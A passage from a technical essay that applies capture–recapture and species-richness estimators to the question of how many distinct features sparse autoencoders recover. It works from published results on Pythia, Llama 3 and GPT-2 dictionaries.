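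Paulo and Belrose chose their double test, with a threshold of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder vectors, to be conservative. The similarities fall into two groups, one for close counterparts and one for largely unrelated latents, so the exact threshold matters less than it would if they were spread evenly. EleutherAI, where both researchers work, explained in a blog post about the same layer that a threshold of 0.7 excludes more than 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder vectors match different partners.

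By this test, two of the dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. About 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose also trained larger SAEs, with 131,000 latents, on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, and two of these shared only 30%. Within Pythia, the overlap was almost constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

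Paulo and Belrose released the preprint in January 2025. The version published at ICLR in 2026 repeats all three percentages and mainly changes the wording. The preprint called unmatched latents "orphans" and suggested that close to 60% of learned features might depend on the seed, a remark Paulo and Belrose later dropped. EleutherAI's blog post gives a different figure, 53% of latents shared, for the same layer, dictionary size and amount of data. The post and the paper report identical average similarities and explanation scores, so they may describe the same pair of SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose do not explain the difference.

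### From 42% shared to 78,000 features

If two dictionaries each have F features and share a fraction s of them, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is F²/(sF), or F/s. This gives about 78,000 features for Pythia (32,768/0.42) and about 437,000 for Llama (131,072/0.30). Both totals, like those below, are new calculations from the published percentages.

The two Pythia dictionaries together contain F(2 − s), or about 51,800, different features, so the estimate implies that both runs missed another 26,200. The Webster–Kemp formula gives a standard error of only about 390 features, though it does not strictly apply to lists of fixed length. Rounding the shared fraction to a whole percentage matters more, because a reported 42% could be anything from 41.5%, which gives a total of 79,000, to 42.5%, which gives 77,100. The blog post's shared fraction of 53% would give a total of only 62,000.

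The estimate for Llama is larger partly because its dictionaries are four times the size. The dictionary size, F, is in the numerator of the formula, and the experimenter chooses it. If the shared fraction stayed the same, doubling F would double the estimated number of features. But Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features, so the estimate grows even faster than F.

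### What equal detection predicts for nine runs

A pair of runs cannot show whether all features are equally easy to find, but nine runs can. If N is 78,000 and every feature has the same detection probability p, then p must be F/N, because on average a dictionary contains Np features. F/N equals s, so p is 0.42. A latent from one run then has no match in a given other run with probability 0.58, and no match in any of the eight others with probability

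$$0.58^8 \approx 0.013$$

Equal detection therefore predicts about 420 unmatched latents in each dictionary. At 35%, the observed number is about 11,500, or 27 times as many.

One could instead fit p to the nine-run result. Solving (1 − p)⁸ = 0.35 gives a detection probability of about 12% and a total of 266,000 features. But two runs would then share only about 12% of their latents, and they actually share 42%, so no single value of p fits both observations.

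The blog post's data fail the same test with only three runs. In the first SAE, 47% of the latents had no match in the second, and adding a third SAE lowered this to 35%. If every feature were equally likely to be detected, it should have fallen to 0.47², or 22%. The second and third SAEs mostly matched the same latents in the first.

Unequal detection probabilities would produce this pattern, as they did for the common and rare birds in the Breeding Bird Survey. The matched latents would be features that almost every run finds, while many of the unmatched ones would be features that few runs find. But the same pattern would appear if many latents did not represent any fixed feature and each run produced its own set of them. The estimates below do not account for this possibility.

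### The share of latents found in only one run

Paulo and Belrose measured how the share of unmatched latents falls as more SAEs are compared. They ran the matching algorithm on all 36 pairs of SAEs. Then, for each number of SAEs from two to nine, they took every possible combination and used each SAE in it as the base in turn. With five SAEs, there are 126 combinations and five choices of base for each. They recorded the share of the base's latents that had no match in the rest of the combination, and averaged the results for each number of SAEs.

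We write u_T for this average with T runs. A single run has no other run to match, so u₁ = 1. With two runs, u₂ is 1 − s, or 0.58, and with nine runs, u₉ is about 0.35. Adding the dictionaries to a common list one at a time shows that these values give the same information as an ecologist's accumulation curve.

The first dictionary contributes F features. A share u₂ of the second dictionary's latents has no match in the first, so it adds Fu₂ new features. The third adds the latents that are in neither of the first two, which is a share u₃, and so on. The number of distinct features after T runs is therefore

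$$D_T = F\,(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_T)$$

This assumes that if a latent in one run matches a latent in a second run, and that second latent matches one in a third run, then the first and third also match. A threshold of 0.7 does not guarantee this, because two directions can each lie 45 degrees from a third and be perpendicular to each other. Close and distant pairs are clearly separated, which suggests that such cases are uncommon, but nobody has published a count for these SAEs.

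Paulo and Belrose plot the whole curve but state only its value at nine runs. D₉ must still lie in a fairly narrow range. The values u₃ to u₈ are at least u₉. Each added run also lowers the average by no more than the previous run did, because latents that match easily tend to match early. The curve therefore lies on or below the straight line from 0.58 at two runs to 0.35 at nine. Summing the lowest possible values gives 4.03F and summing the highest gives 4.72F, so D₉ is between 132,000 and 155,000 distinct features.

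The Lincoln–Petersen estimate from two runs was 78,000 features in the layer. If unmatched latents count as features, the nine runs produced at least 132,000 under the same matching rule, so the estimate is far too low.

About 103,000 of these distinct features appeared in only one run, since each of the nine dictionaries has 0.35F features found in no other. These would fill more than three dictionaries. The 29,000 to 51,000 that appeared in two or more runs would fill between 0.9 and 1.6.

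### How much of the next dictionary would be new

The same quantity u_T also estimates the share of latents in a further dictionary that would be new. If each of T dictionaries has Fu_T latents that appear in no other, the number of features seen exactly once is f₁ = TFu_T. The Good–Turing estimate of the number of new features in the next dictionary is f₁/T = Fu_T, which is a share u_T of its F latents. The estimated coverage is 1 − u_T, the chance that a random latent from the next dictionary matches one found in an earlier run.

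A tenth dictionary should therefore have about 35% new features, or 11,500. This estimate is slightly too high, because the true expected share is u₁₀ and the curve is still falling. Between two and nine runs, the curve falls by 0.23 in seven steps, an average of 0.033 per step. The steps shrink, so the next drop should be no larger than this average, which puts the expected share of new features between 32% and 35%.

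*A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* reaches the same estimate by leaving out one sample at a time. Removing one of the nine SAEs loses the features that appear in no other SAE, and the average loss over all nine removals is exactly f₁/9. For nine dictionaries of this size, the paper's bound on the random part of the error is about 80 features, or a quarter of a percentage point. The bound assumes that features appear independently, which is only roughly true for SAEs.

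This estimate requires much weaker assumptions than an estimate of the total does. Its model allows infinitely many possible features, as long as each sample contains a finite number on average, which is always true of an SAE. One can therefore predict how much of the next dictionary will be new without deciding whether a complete list of the network's features exists. In either case, about a third of the latents in a tenth SAE would have no counterpart among the first nine, which is discouraging for someone who wants to use nine SAEs to check a model for a dangerous behaviour.

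### The Chao bound after nine runs

The Chao lower bound also uses f₂, the number of features that appear in exactly two runs, and this follows from the difference between successive values of u. Suppose a latent in the base run has no match in T − 2 other runs but finds one when the last run joins. It is then in exactly two of the T runs. The share of such latents is u_{T−1} − u_T. Each feature found in exactly two runs satisfies this description for two ordered choices of base and last run, out of T(T − 1) possible choices. Averaging over the choices gives

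$$f_2 = \frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,F\,(u_{T-1}-u_T)$$

Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, state the bound for T lists under a model in which each species has its own detection probability, constant from one list to the next. Substituting f₁ and f₂ into their formula gives the number of features that all T runs missed:

$$f_0 \ge \frac{T-1}{T}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{F\,u_T^2}{u_{T-1}-u_T}$$

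At T = 2 the right-hand side is F(1 − s)²/s, and adding the F(2 − s) features that the two runs found gives F/s, which is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate again. The figure of 78,000 is therefore a minimum, and more runs can raise it. In the blog post's three-run comparison, F × 0.35² divided by the drop of 0.12 gives about 33,000 unseen features. Adding the 60,000 that the three runs found gives 93,000, which is 50% more than the 62,000 estimated from the first two runs. This calculation is rougher than the one for the paper, because the post reports the fall from 47% to 35% for only one base SAE.

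With nine runs, the bound depends on u₈ − u₉, the last step of the curve. Paulo and Belrose plot u₈ without stating its value, so the table gives the bound for three possible differences. The last column adds the number of features already found in the nine runs, using the range that each difference allows for that number.

| u₈ − u₉ | Unseen features, at least | Found and unseen together, at least |
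|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 201,000 | about 350,000 |
| 0.01 | 401,000 | about 550,000 |
| 0.005 | 803,000 | about 950,000 |

Halving the difference doubles the estimated number of unseen features. The last step determines the result because it measures how often a feature turns up twice. If tens of thousands of features appear once and hardly any appear a second time, the pool they come from must be very large. If the difference were zero, the formula would divide by zero. Chao and Colwell provide a substitute formula for that case, which would give an estimate of 4.7 billion unseen features here.

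The largest difference consistent with the data is the average step, 0.033. This gives at least 122,000 unseen features and at least 277,000 in total, three and a half times the estimate from two runs. Readers can compute the exact figure from EleutherAI's *sae_overlap* (2024), the code that accompanies the paper, which includes the trained SAEs, the matchings between them and the plotting program.

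The estimate is a minimum only if the unmatched latents are real features that the other runs missed. The bound contains the square of f₁, so it is very sensitive to false entries among the features seen once. If half of them were artefacts of one training run and f₂ stayed the same, the estimated number of unseen features would fall to a quarter of its value. Field surveys rarely have this problem on such a scale, because botanists seldom record plants that don't exist. In the SAE data, features seen once make up at least two thirds of all distinct features found.

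### A power law with an offset

Paulo and Belrose describe the fall in u_T as slow. They report that a power law with an added constant fits it significantly better than one without. Such a curve has the form

$$u_T = c + a\,T^{-b}$$

where a and b are positive and c is the offset. As T grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and u_T approaches c. They do not give the fitted values in the text, but any positive offset has a drastic consequence. However many SAEs one has already trained, the next one adds at least cF new features, so the number of distinct features after T runs is at least cFT. If c were 0.2, the thousandth run would still find more than 6,500 features that none of the previous 999 had found. Taken literally, the curve implies that the number of features has no limit.

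The count can be unlimited even without an offset. The total number of features that could turn up is F times the sum of u_T over infinitely many runs. With c = 0, this sum is finite only if b is greater than 1. A pure power law through 0.58 at two runs and 0.35 at nine has b of about 0.34, so its sum also grows without limit, though more slowly than with an offset.

A finite list of features would eventually produce a different curve. If the rarest feature has detection probability p_min, then u_T is at most (1 − p_min)^(T−1), which in the end falls faster than any power law. But when p_min is small, this only becomes visible after a very large number of runs. Two invented populations illustrate the problem, each with a group of easy features and a group of hard ones:

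| | Smaller population | Larger population |
|---|---|---|
| Easy features: share of each dictionary | 62% | 65% |
| Easy features: detection probability | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Hard features: share of each dictionary | 38% | 35% |
| Hard features: detection probability | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Number of hard features | 1.2 million | 11.6 million |
| Unmatched share with two runs | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Unmatched share with nine runs | 0.35 | 0.35 |

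Both populations reproduce the two percentages that Paulo and Belrose report. Their curves differ by at most about one percentage point between two and nine runs, then separate slowly. Half of the hard latents would have a match after about 70 runs with the smaller population and about 700 with the larger. If a third of each run's latents were instead unique to that run, those latents would never have matches, but the curve over nine runs would look almost the same as the larger population's.

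The fitted offset therefore depends on extrapolating from eight points. Paulo and Belrose computed all eight from overlapping combinations of the same nine SAEs, so they are less informative than eight independent measurements. The curve can look very smooth and still differ from what nine new seeds would give. Their preprint cautiously describes a number of orphans that are always present when one trains a small number of SAEs. The conference version makes a slightly stronger claim, that a certain number of latents will never find a counterpart.

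The count had not levelled off after nine runs, and a tenth would still have added about a third of a dictionary. Finding out whether a hundredth run would add as much requires experiments with more seeds, such as the 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2.

### How often unmatched latents activate

If unmatched latents are features that other runs missed, the most likely reason they were missed is that they are rare. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and leaving out a feature that occurs in few texts adds little to its reconstruction error. A similar prediction follows from Peng and colleagues' recovery principle, under which a small SAE approximately recovers the most prevalent atoms.

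The data partly support this. Paulo and Belrose counted how often each latent of one SAE activated over 10 million tokens of the Pile. The most frequently active latents had a counterpart in each of the eight other runs, and the least frequently active had none. Gerasimov and colleagues later found the same tendency in GPT-2, where unstable latents activated on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%.

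But many unmatched latents activated more often than latents with a match in every run. Over part of the similarity range, latents that were more similar across runs activated less often. This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that runs sample from a fixed list of features and miss the rare ones, since frequent features should be easy to find.

EleutherAI's blog post suggests that these frequent latents result from feature splitting and absorption. Absorption happens when a specific latent activates in place of a general one that also applies. For example, an SAE may have one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", and only the second activates on "lion". If another run absorbs different words, the two runs' general latents may be too dissimilar to match. The comparison then counts them as two unmatched latents, even though both runs learned the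 general feature, and the estimated total goes up.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause. Longer training should increase absorption, but in their experiments it made the runs agree more. They also found no absorption in these SAEs, although they warn that the available measure was developed mostly for a different part of the network. The frequent unmatched latents therefore remain unexplained, and they are the strongest sign in this experiment that f₁ does not consist only of rare features.

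### Whether unmatched latents have a clear meaning

One can also judge the unmatched latents by what they respond to. If they were noise, one could discard them and count only the features that recur. To test this, Paulo and Belrose showed a language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 examples of text on which a latent activates and had it write a short explanation of the latent. They then gave the model this explanation with 100 passages on which the latent activates and 100 on which it does not, and asked it to tell them apart. The latent's detection score is the fraction of passages the model classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5 on average.

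The average score across the dictionaries was 0.72, with a quarter of the latents below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80. Latents with matches in more runs scored higher on average, and most latents with low similarity to their partner had low or average scores. But a significant fraction of the latents that appeared in only one SAE scored well. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. The closest partner the algorithm could assign it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10, and the partner's explanation concerned characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

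Another unmatched latent, with a score of 0.91, responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language. Its partner responded to punctuation and short connecting words and scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Both explanations for a matched pair with a similarity of 0.75 described percent signs, and they scored 0.95 and 0.97. Paulo and Belrose selected the unmatched examples for a high score in one run and a low one in the other, so these examples show that such latents exist but are weak evidence of how common they are.

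They infer from these scores that a single run probably misses some interpretable features. Capture–recapture relies on the same inference, and the Supreme Court latent is a good example of it. Legal citations are a recognisable kind of text, the network plausibly represents something about them, and the second SAE had no latent in that direction.

However, Heap et al. (2026) conclude in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high overall scores do not by themselves guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the network learned and uses. A latent can have a clear description simply because the text where it activates has a clear pattern. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also notes that a latent's description from one run need not carry over to another run if the latent has no counterpart there.

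The scores therefore rule out treating every unmatched latent as noise, which would be the simplest way to defend a small total. They do not show that all 103,000 features found only once describe something the network uses, and the Chao bound depends on most of them doing so. A researcher could estimate the fraction that do and scale f₁ by it before applying the bound.

### The conclusion Paulo and Belrose draw

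Paulo and Belrose view an SAE as giving a useful decomposition rather than a universal list of features, and they do not take the unmatched latents as evidence that many more features remain to be found. They cite both the low overlap and its trend with scale. If SAEs were approaching one true set of features, larger dictionaries should agree more, but in their experiments larger dictionaries agree less. They had expected some disagreement because the loss function has many local minima, but less than they found.

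There is strong evidence that none of these SAEs lists all the features in the layer, because the other eight keep finding interpretable latents that it lacks. The evidence that no complete list exists is weaker. Even if the list is fixed, agreement can fall as dictionaries grow, because a larger dictionary has room for rarer features and different runs may pick different ones. Both invented populations in the table above have a fixed list, and both produce the same low overlap between pairs and the same large unmatched share after nine runs.

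If the runs are surveys of a fixed list of features, the nine Pythia dictionaries give an estimate of at least 277,000 features, with no upper limit. On Paulo and Belrose's view, that number would mainly describe how many ways there are to divide this layer's activations with 32,768 directions at a time. The two views make different predictions for a much larger number of runs. If the list is fixed, however long, the latents without a match will gradually be matched as runs are added.

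## Ninety-six dictionaries trained on one layer of GPT-2

Nine runs are too few to distinguish a latent that appears once in twenty runs from one that appears once in a thousand. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on a single layer of GPT-2, so each latent can be checked for a match in 95 other SAEs instead of eight.

The activations came from the residual stream after layer 7. The residual stream is the vector that every layer reads and adds its output to, so it carries the results of all earlier layers, whereas the Pythia SAEs were trained on the output of a single MLP. Each GPT-2 SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active on any token, and was trained on 1 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text.

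A latent from the anchor run has a match in another run if that run contains a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. X is the number of other runs in which the latent has a match, so its reappearance rate is X/95. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The last column below gives their percentages as numbers of latents.

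| | Other runs with a match (X) | Share of latents | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 0 to 4 | 9.8% | about 1,600 |
| In between | 5 to 90 | 38.0% | about 6,200 |
| Stable | 91 to 95 | 52.2% | about 8,600 |

The mean rate is about 0.75, so the latents in between must average roughly 0.6 to 0.65. If every feature had a detection probability of 0.75, X would be close to 71, with a standard deviation of about 4. Fewer than one latent in a million would be stable, and almost none would be unstable. In fact, 62% of the latents are in one of these two groups.

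The mean rate is also the average fraction of its latents that the anchor shares with another run, so it corresponds to the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia. The GPT-2 runs agree much more than the Pythia runs. The shares in the table imply that 7% to 20% of the latents in a GPT-2 dictionary would have no match among eight other runs, compared with 35% in Pythia. Some of this difference comes from Paulo and Belrose's stricter matching rule. The GPT-2 dictionaries are also half the size of the Pythia ones and come from a different place in a different model.

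### A second pair of percentages for the same layer

Elsewhere in the paper, Gerasimov and colleagues report different values for TopK SAEs of the same size on the same layer, with 44.7% of latents stable and 8.0% unstable. They do not explain the difference. Longer training can't account for it, because that would make more latents stable, whereas here the stable and unstable shares are both smaller.

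The second pair may come from fewer runs, since it is part of a comparison across layers and models, and a related chart of GPT-2's layers uses 21 SAEs per layer. With 20 other runs, the boundaries are at exactly 19 matches and exactly one, so the group sizes depend on whether latents on the boundary count. If they do, the stable group should stay about the same size or grow, because a latent with a true match probability of 0.9 has a 39% chance of at least 19 matches in 20 runs but only a 3% chance of at least 91 in 95. If they don't, a latent needs a match in all 20 runs to be stable and in none to be unstable, which would make both groups smaller. That fits the direction of the difference, but it is a guess.

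The estimates below use the first pair, which comes from the main experiment with 96 runs. Using the second pair would reduce the number of unstable latents, and of the features they represent, by about a fifth. The totals would fall by less because they also include the other latents.

### Weighting each latent by its detection probability

Dividing the dictionary size by the mean rate gives 16,384/0.75, or about 21,800 features. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, and it is again too low. A feature with detection probability 0.9 is nine times as likely to be in the anchor run as one with probability 0.1, so the mean rate over the anchor's latents is higher than the mean detection probability over all features.

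Suppose a layer has 10 features that every run finds and 100 that each have a 0.1 probability of being found in a given run. A run then has about 20 latents, 10 of each kind, with a mean probability of 0.55. Dividing 20 by 0.55 gives about 36 features, although there are 110. The correct calculation divides 1 by each latent's probability and adds the results. A latent with probability 1 counts as one feature, and a latent with probability 0.1 counts as ten, because a run finds only about one in ten such features. The total is 10 × 1 + 10 × 10, or 110.

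Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It works for any mixture of probabilities, because feature i is in the anchor run with probability pᵢ and contributes 1/pᵢ when it is:

$$E\left[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{anchor}} \frac{1}{p_i}\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\cdot\frac{1}{p_i} = N$$

The formula requires every feature to have some chance of appearing, and it uses the true probabilities, which the reappearance rates only approximate. The approximation hardly matters for stable latents, since 1/0.95 and 1/0.99 are both close to 1, but it matters a great deal for unstable ones. A latent with no match in 95 runs has an observed rate of zero, which would give it infinite weight. Its true probability could be one in a million, or it could be as high as 3%, in which case the latent represents about 32 features.

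Estimating p from X also requires the runs to be independent. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that separate runs share a training set, so they are independent only given that set. The same applies to the GPT-2 runs. Their reappearance rates estimate the chance that a new seed finds a feature, given the same training tokens, dictionary size and sparsity. Changing any of these could change the rates.

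### The number of distinct features in 96 runs

One can avoid infinite weights by first asking a more modest question, which is how many distinct features the 96 runs found between them. A latent with X matches in other runs represents a feature that appears in X + 1 of the 96 dictionaries. If each of those X + 1 latents counts as 1/(X + 1), together they add up to one feature. Summing over all latents in all runs therefore gives the number of distinct features, and this equals the average over possible anchor runs of

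$$D_{96} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{anchor}} \frac{96}{X_i+1}$$

This is the same count as the sum of unmatched shares in the Pythia experiment, written in terms of individual latents. It also assumes that matches are consistent across runs and that no run has two latents for the same feature.

Each stable latent counts as between 96/96 and 96/92 features, so the 8,600 stable latents represent about 8,600 to 8,900 features. An unstable latent counts as 19.2 features if it has four matches and 96 if it has none, so the 1,600 unstable latents represent between 31,000 and 154,000 features. The latents in between have weights from 1.05 to 16, and the mean rate limits their total to between about 9,400 and 44,000. These totals and the others below are new calculations from the published percentages.

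| | Latents in one run | Distinct features in 96 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 8,600 | 8,600 to 8,900 |
| In between | 6,200 | 9,400 to 44,000 |
| Unstable | 1,600 | 31,000 to 154,000 |
| Total | 16,384 | 49,000 to 207,000 |

Even at the low end, the total is more than twice the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. The unstable latents make up a tenth of a dictionary but between 37% and 90% of the distinct features. The range is wide because the published percentages group latents that have no match with those that have one to four.

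Small errors among the unstable latents also have large effects on the total. Dead latents are one possible source of error. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term to keep latents from dying, but some may have remained, because they excluded latents that never activated on the evaluation tokens from one of their analyses. A hundred dead latents out of 16,384 would be a good result by the usual standards of SAE training. But if each of the 96 runs had that many, and they pointed in arbitrary directions that matched nothing, they would add 9,600 false features to the total.

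The count is also incomplete, because it leaves out features that all 96 runs missed. A latent with detection probability p has an expected weight of

$$E\left[\frac{96}{X+1}\right] = \frac{1-(1-p)^{96}}{p}$$

which is the correct weight, 1/p, multiplied by the chance that at least one of the 96 runs finds the feature. For p = 0.05 this chance is 99%, for p = 0.01 it is 62%, and for p = 0.001 it is only 9%. A latent of the last kind should count as 1,000 features but on average counts as 92.

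The Good–Turing estimate is more reassuring. It predicts that a 97th dictionary would contain about as many new features as one run has latents with no match in the other 95, which is at most 1,600, or 9.8% of the dictionary. The 96 runs therefore cover at least 90% of the latents in a new dictionary, compared with about 65% for the nine Pythia runs. As with Corbet's butterflies, the total number of unseen features could still be very large, even though they would make up a small share of the next dictionary.

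### How much the unstable latents contribute

If most distinct features come from unstable latents, it matters whether those latents do anything useful. Multiplying the average activation frequencies from earlier (0.18% of tokens for unstable latents and 0.44% for stable ones) by the number of latents in each group gives about 38 stable latents and only three unstable ones among the 64 active on a typical token. Stable latents also reach very high activations more often.

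Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen stable latents in a trained SAE to zero and measured the explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE still reproduces. They did the same with four times as many unstable latents, to make up for their lower activity. They repeated the random selection ten times for each number of latents. Removing the unstable latents changed the explained variance only slightly, while removing far fewer stable ones reduced it substantially.

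A second test replaced GPT-2's activations at layer 7 with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The result was similar. Removing many unstable latents did modest damage, and removing far fewer stable ones did much more.

Unstable latents activate less often than stable ones, and each activation also seems to matter less on average. Four unstable latents together activate on about 0.72% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for one stable latent, so the test removed more activations from the unstable group, but the effect was still smaller.

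However, both measures average over ordinary web text. A feature that strongly affects the model's output on one token in a million barely changes either average, but could be what a safety researcher is looking for. The tests also removed random groups of latents, so a few important ones could have gone unnoticed among many that do little. The tests support ignoring unstable latents as a group when the aim is to reconstruct typical activations, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular one can be ignored.

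### Word fragments and phrases

The unstable latents also respond to a different kind of text than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B write an explanation of each latent from 15 pieces of text, then predict whether the latent would activate on 14 others. Stable latents were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect score. Among the explanations that scored above 0.7, those for unstable latents often mention letters and parts of words, such as words that begin with "Tor" or contain "cran". Those for stable latents more often describe how words are used, for example reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer".

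The team counted how often certain words appear in the explanations:

| Reappearance rate | Explanations | "substring" | "starting" | "phrase" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,020 | 38.9% | 27.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 220 | 20.9% | 8.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,053 | 12.1% | 5.0% | 31.3% |
| 0.95 or above | 6,547 | 11.3% | 5.2% | 32.0% |

Much of the change happens between the first two rows. Latents that reappear in 5% to 10% of runs are still rare, but their explanations mention phrases five times as often as those of latents that almost never reappear. So the latents in the first row seem to be a different kind of latent from the rest, which would be surprising if they were just the rarest members of a single population.

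GPT-5 could usually tell the two groups apart from the explanations alone. After seeing 50 labelled examples of each, without being told what the labels meant, it classified 88 of 100 new explanations correctly. Unstable latents can still be meaningful. If Qwen scored all of the roughly 1,600 unstable latents in a run, about 64% of them have an explanation that scored above 0.7, compared with 77% of the stable ones.

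Word fragments could also explain a large count without any artefacts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, many of them parts of words, and the layer probably still carries some information about which token it is processing. If there are tens of thousands of fragments and each run can learn features for only about a thousand, different runs will mostly learn different ones. A total of 31,000 to 154,000 rare features would then be quite plausible, but it would mainly count spellings and be of little use to a researcher who wants to know how many concepts the layer represents.

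A competing explanation is the shared lower-dimensional region that Gerasimov and colleagues described and imitated with synthetic data. If it is correct, the fragments named in the explanations may reflect how a run happened to divide the region, and more runs would keep producing new fragments.

### Building a dictionary from the pool

Gerasimov and colleagues also combined the runs into a pool of distinct features. They went through the latents of all source runs in order and added a latent only if its similarity to every latent already in the pool was below 0.7. This gives a direct count of distinct features, but the count can depend on the order. Suppose latent B is similar to both A and C, but A and C are not similar to each other. The pool will contain only B if B comes first, but both A and C if A comes first, because the rule then discards B and keeps C. Their chart shows the pool's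 size for several numbers of source runs, which provides a check on the range of 49,000 to 207,000 for all 96.

They then estimated how often each pooled feature reappears and built new SAEs with 16,384 latents, each from the most reproducible features, the least reproducible ones or a random sample of the pool. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the SAE built from the most reproducible features explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and the one built from the random sample came close to this. The SAE built from the least reproducible features did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same amount of training.

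The last result is the most informative for counting features. The pool contains enough rarely seen latents to fill a whole dictionary, but such a dictionary is a worse starting point than noise. The rare features therefore cannot replace the common ones, however many there are. One reason may be that they lie in the same limited region of the activation space and leave the rest uncovered.

The SAE made from the most reproducible features also did about as well as an ordinary one on standard tests. It was slightly better at detecting concepts with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and had better explanations (0.850 against 0.818), but was slightly worse at two tasks that involve removing information from the model. A few source runs were enough to get a dictionary of mostly stable features.

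In the abstract for the paper's ICML version, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend using stability between seeds as a practical filter for features that are faithful to the model, and they report no evidence of a trade-off between stability and explained variance in this setting. But in the run they show, all the selected features had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before the final training, and during training some moved to directions that reappear less often than that. The team infers that less stable directions can help reconstruction. This fits poorly with a simple division into real features and artefacts, and it suggests that a filter based on stability would discard some latents that the SAE can use.

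### Ensembles of eight SAEs

Gadgil, Lin and Lee had earlier combined SAEs without removing duplicates. In their simplest method, naive bagging, several SAEs with different starting weights each reconstruct an activation vector, and the ensemble averages the reconstructions. They prove that this is equivalent to one large SAE whose dictionary joins all the individual dictionaries. In their second method, boosting, each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the previous ones failed to reconstruct, which should make it learn different features.

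They tested ensembles of eight SAEs on three models and compared them with a single expanded SAE that had the same total number of latents. To measure stability, they trained five versions of each and looked up, for every latent in one version, the highest cosine similarity to any latent in the others. The average of these similarities was much higher for the ensembles:

| | GELU-1L | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
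|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded SAE | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Eight SAEs, naive bagging | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Eight SAEs, boosting | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Gadgil and colleagues conclude that a larger SAE can have unreliable features and that an ensemble is a better way to get more features. For naive bagging, some of the advantage comes from how they measured it. They compared each latent in an ensemble with the latents in four other ensembles, which contain 32 separately trained SAEs, but compared each latent in the expanded SAE with those in only four other SAEs. A feature with a detection probability of 0.1 has a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of 32 runs but only a 34% chance with four. The ensemble would therefore look more stable even if its individual latents were no more likely to reappear in another SAE.

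The score is closely related to coverage because it measures how well 32 runs account for the latents of eight new ones. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B used JumpReLU, an activation function with a separate learned threshold for each latent. Their average best similarity is 0.63, below the usual threshold of 0.7, so many of their latents must still have no match after 32 further runs. Gadgil and colleagues report only the average, so the number of unmatched latents is unknown.

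Placing dictionaries side by side also produces many duplicates, so counting latents would be a misleading way to count features. By the same calculation as above, eight of the GPT-2 runs would contain 131,072 latents but only about 29,000 to 42,000 distinct features. Duplicates also caused problems in one of Gadgil and colleagues' tests, where the task was to make a classifier of professions ignore gender by removing the 20 latents most related to gender. For telling professors from nurses, naive bagging scored 0.021, compared with 0.047 for the expanded SAE and 0.066 for boosting. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the bagged ensemble had more than 20 similar latents about gender, so removing 20 left others in place.

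Gerasimov and colleagues solve this problem by removing near-copies from their pool. Both methods assume that a set of runs is more informative than any single run, but an ensemble keeps the features that only one run found, whereas the most reproducible dictionary leaves them out.

### Counting features above a chosen detection probability

The rarest latents account for most of the uncertainty, so one could count only the features that a new run would find with at least a stated probability. This count does not require knowing how many almost undetectable features there are, so it avoids the difficulty Link described, in which populations of very different size produce nearly the same data.

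The experiment on pooled dictionaries gives one such count almost directly. The team chose the 16,384 most reproducible features in the pool, and the lowest reappearance probability among them was about 0.3. Roughly 16,400 features therefore reappear in at least 30% of runs. This can be combined with the estimates from the anchor run:

| Features included | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Reappear in at least 95% of runs | 8,600 to 8,900 |
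| Reappear in at least about 30% of runs | about 16,400 |
| Reappear in more than 5% of runs | 18,000 to 53,000 |
| Found at least once in 96 runs | 49,000 to 207,000 |
| All features, including those never found | no upper limit |

The values in the first two rows are fairly precise, but the uncertainty grows quickly in the rows below. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of 21,800 is not far above the value in the second row. It is a poor estimate of the total number of features, but it gives a rough idea of how many a researcher would regularly find when training SAEs of this kind.

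If each run has a 0.3 probability of detecting a feature, nine runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The same chance takes 59 runs at a probability of 0.05 and 299 at 0.01. Nine runs can therefore give a nearly complete list of the common features, and 96 runs can do the same for features that appear in one run out of twenty.

One could also define reproducible features as those that persist in larger dictionaries. In their Gemini experiments, Peng and colleagues compared two seeds for SAEs with 4,096 latents, and 87.0% of the latents had a match in the other run. But the number of latents with a match in every larger dictionary they trained was almost the same for both seeds, at 2,974 and 2,979.

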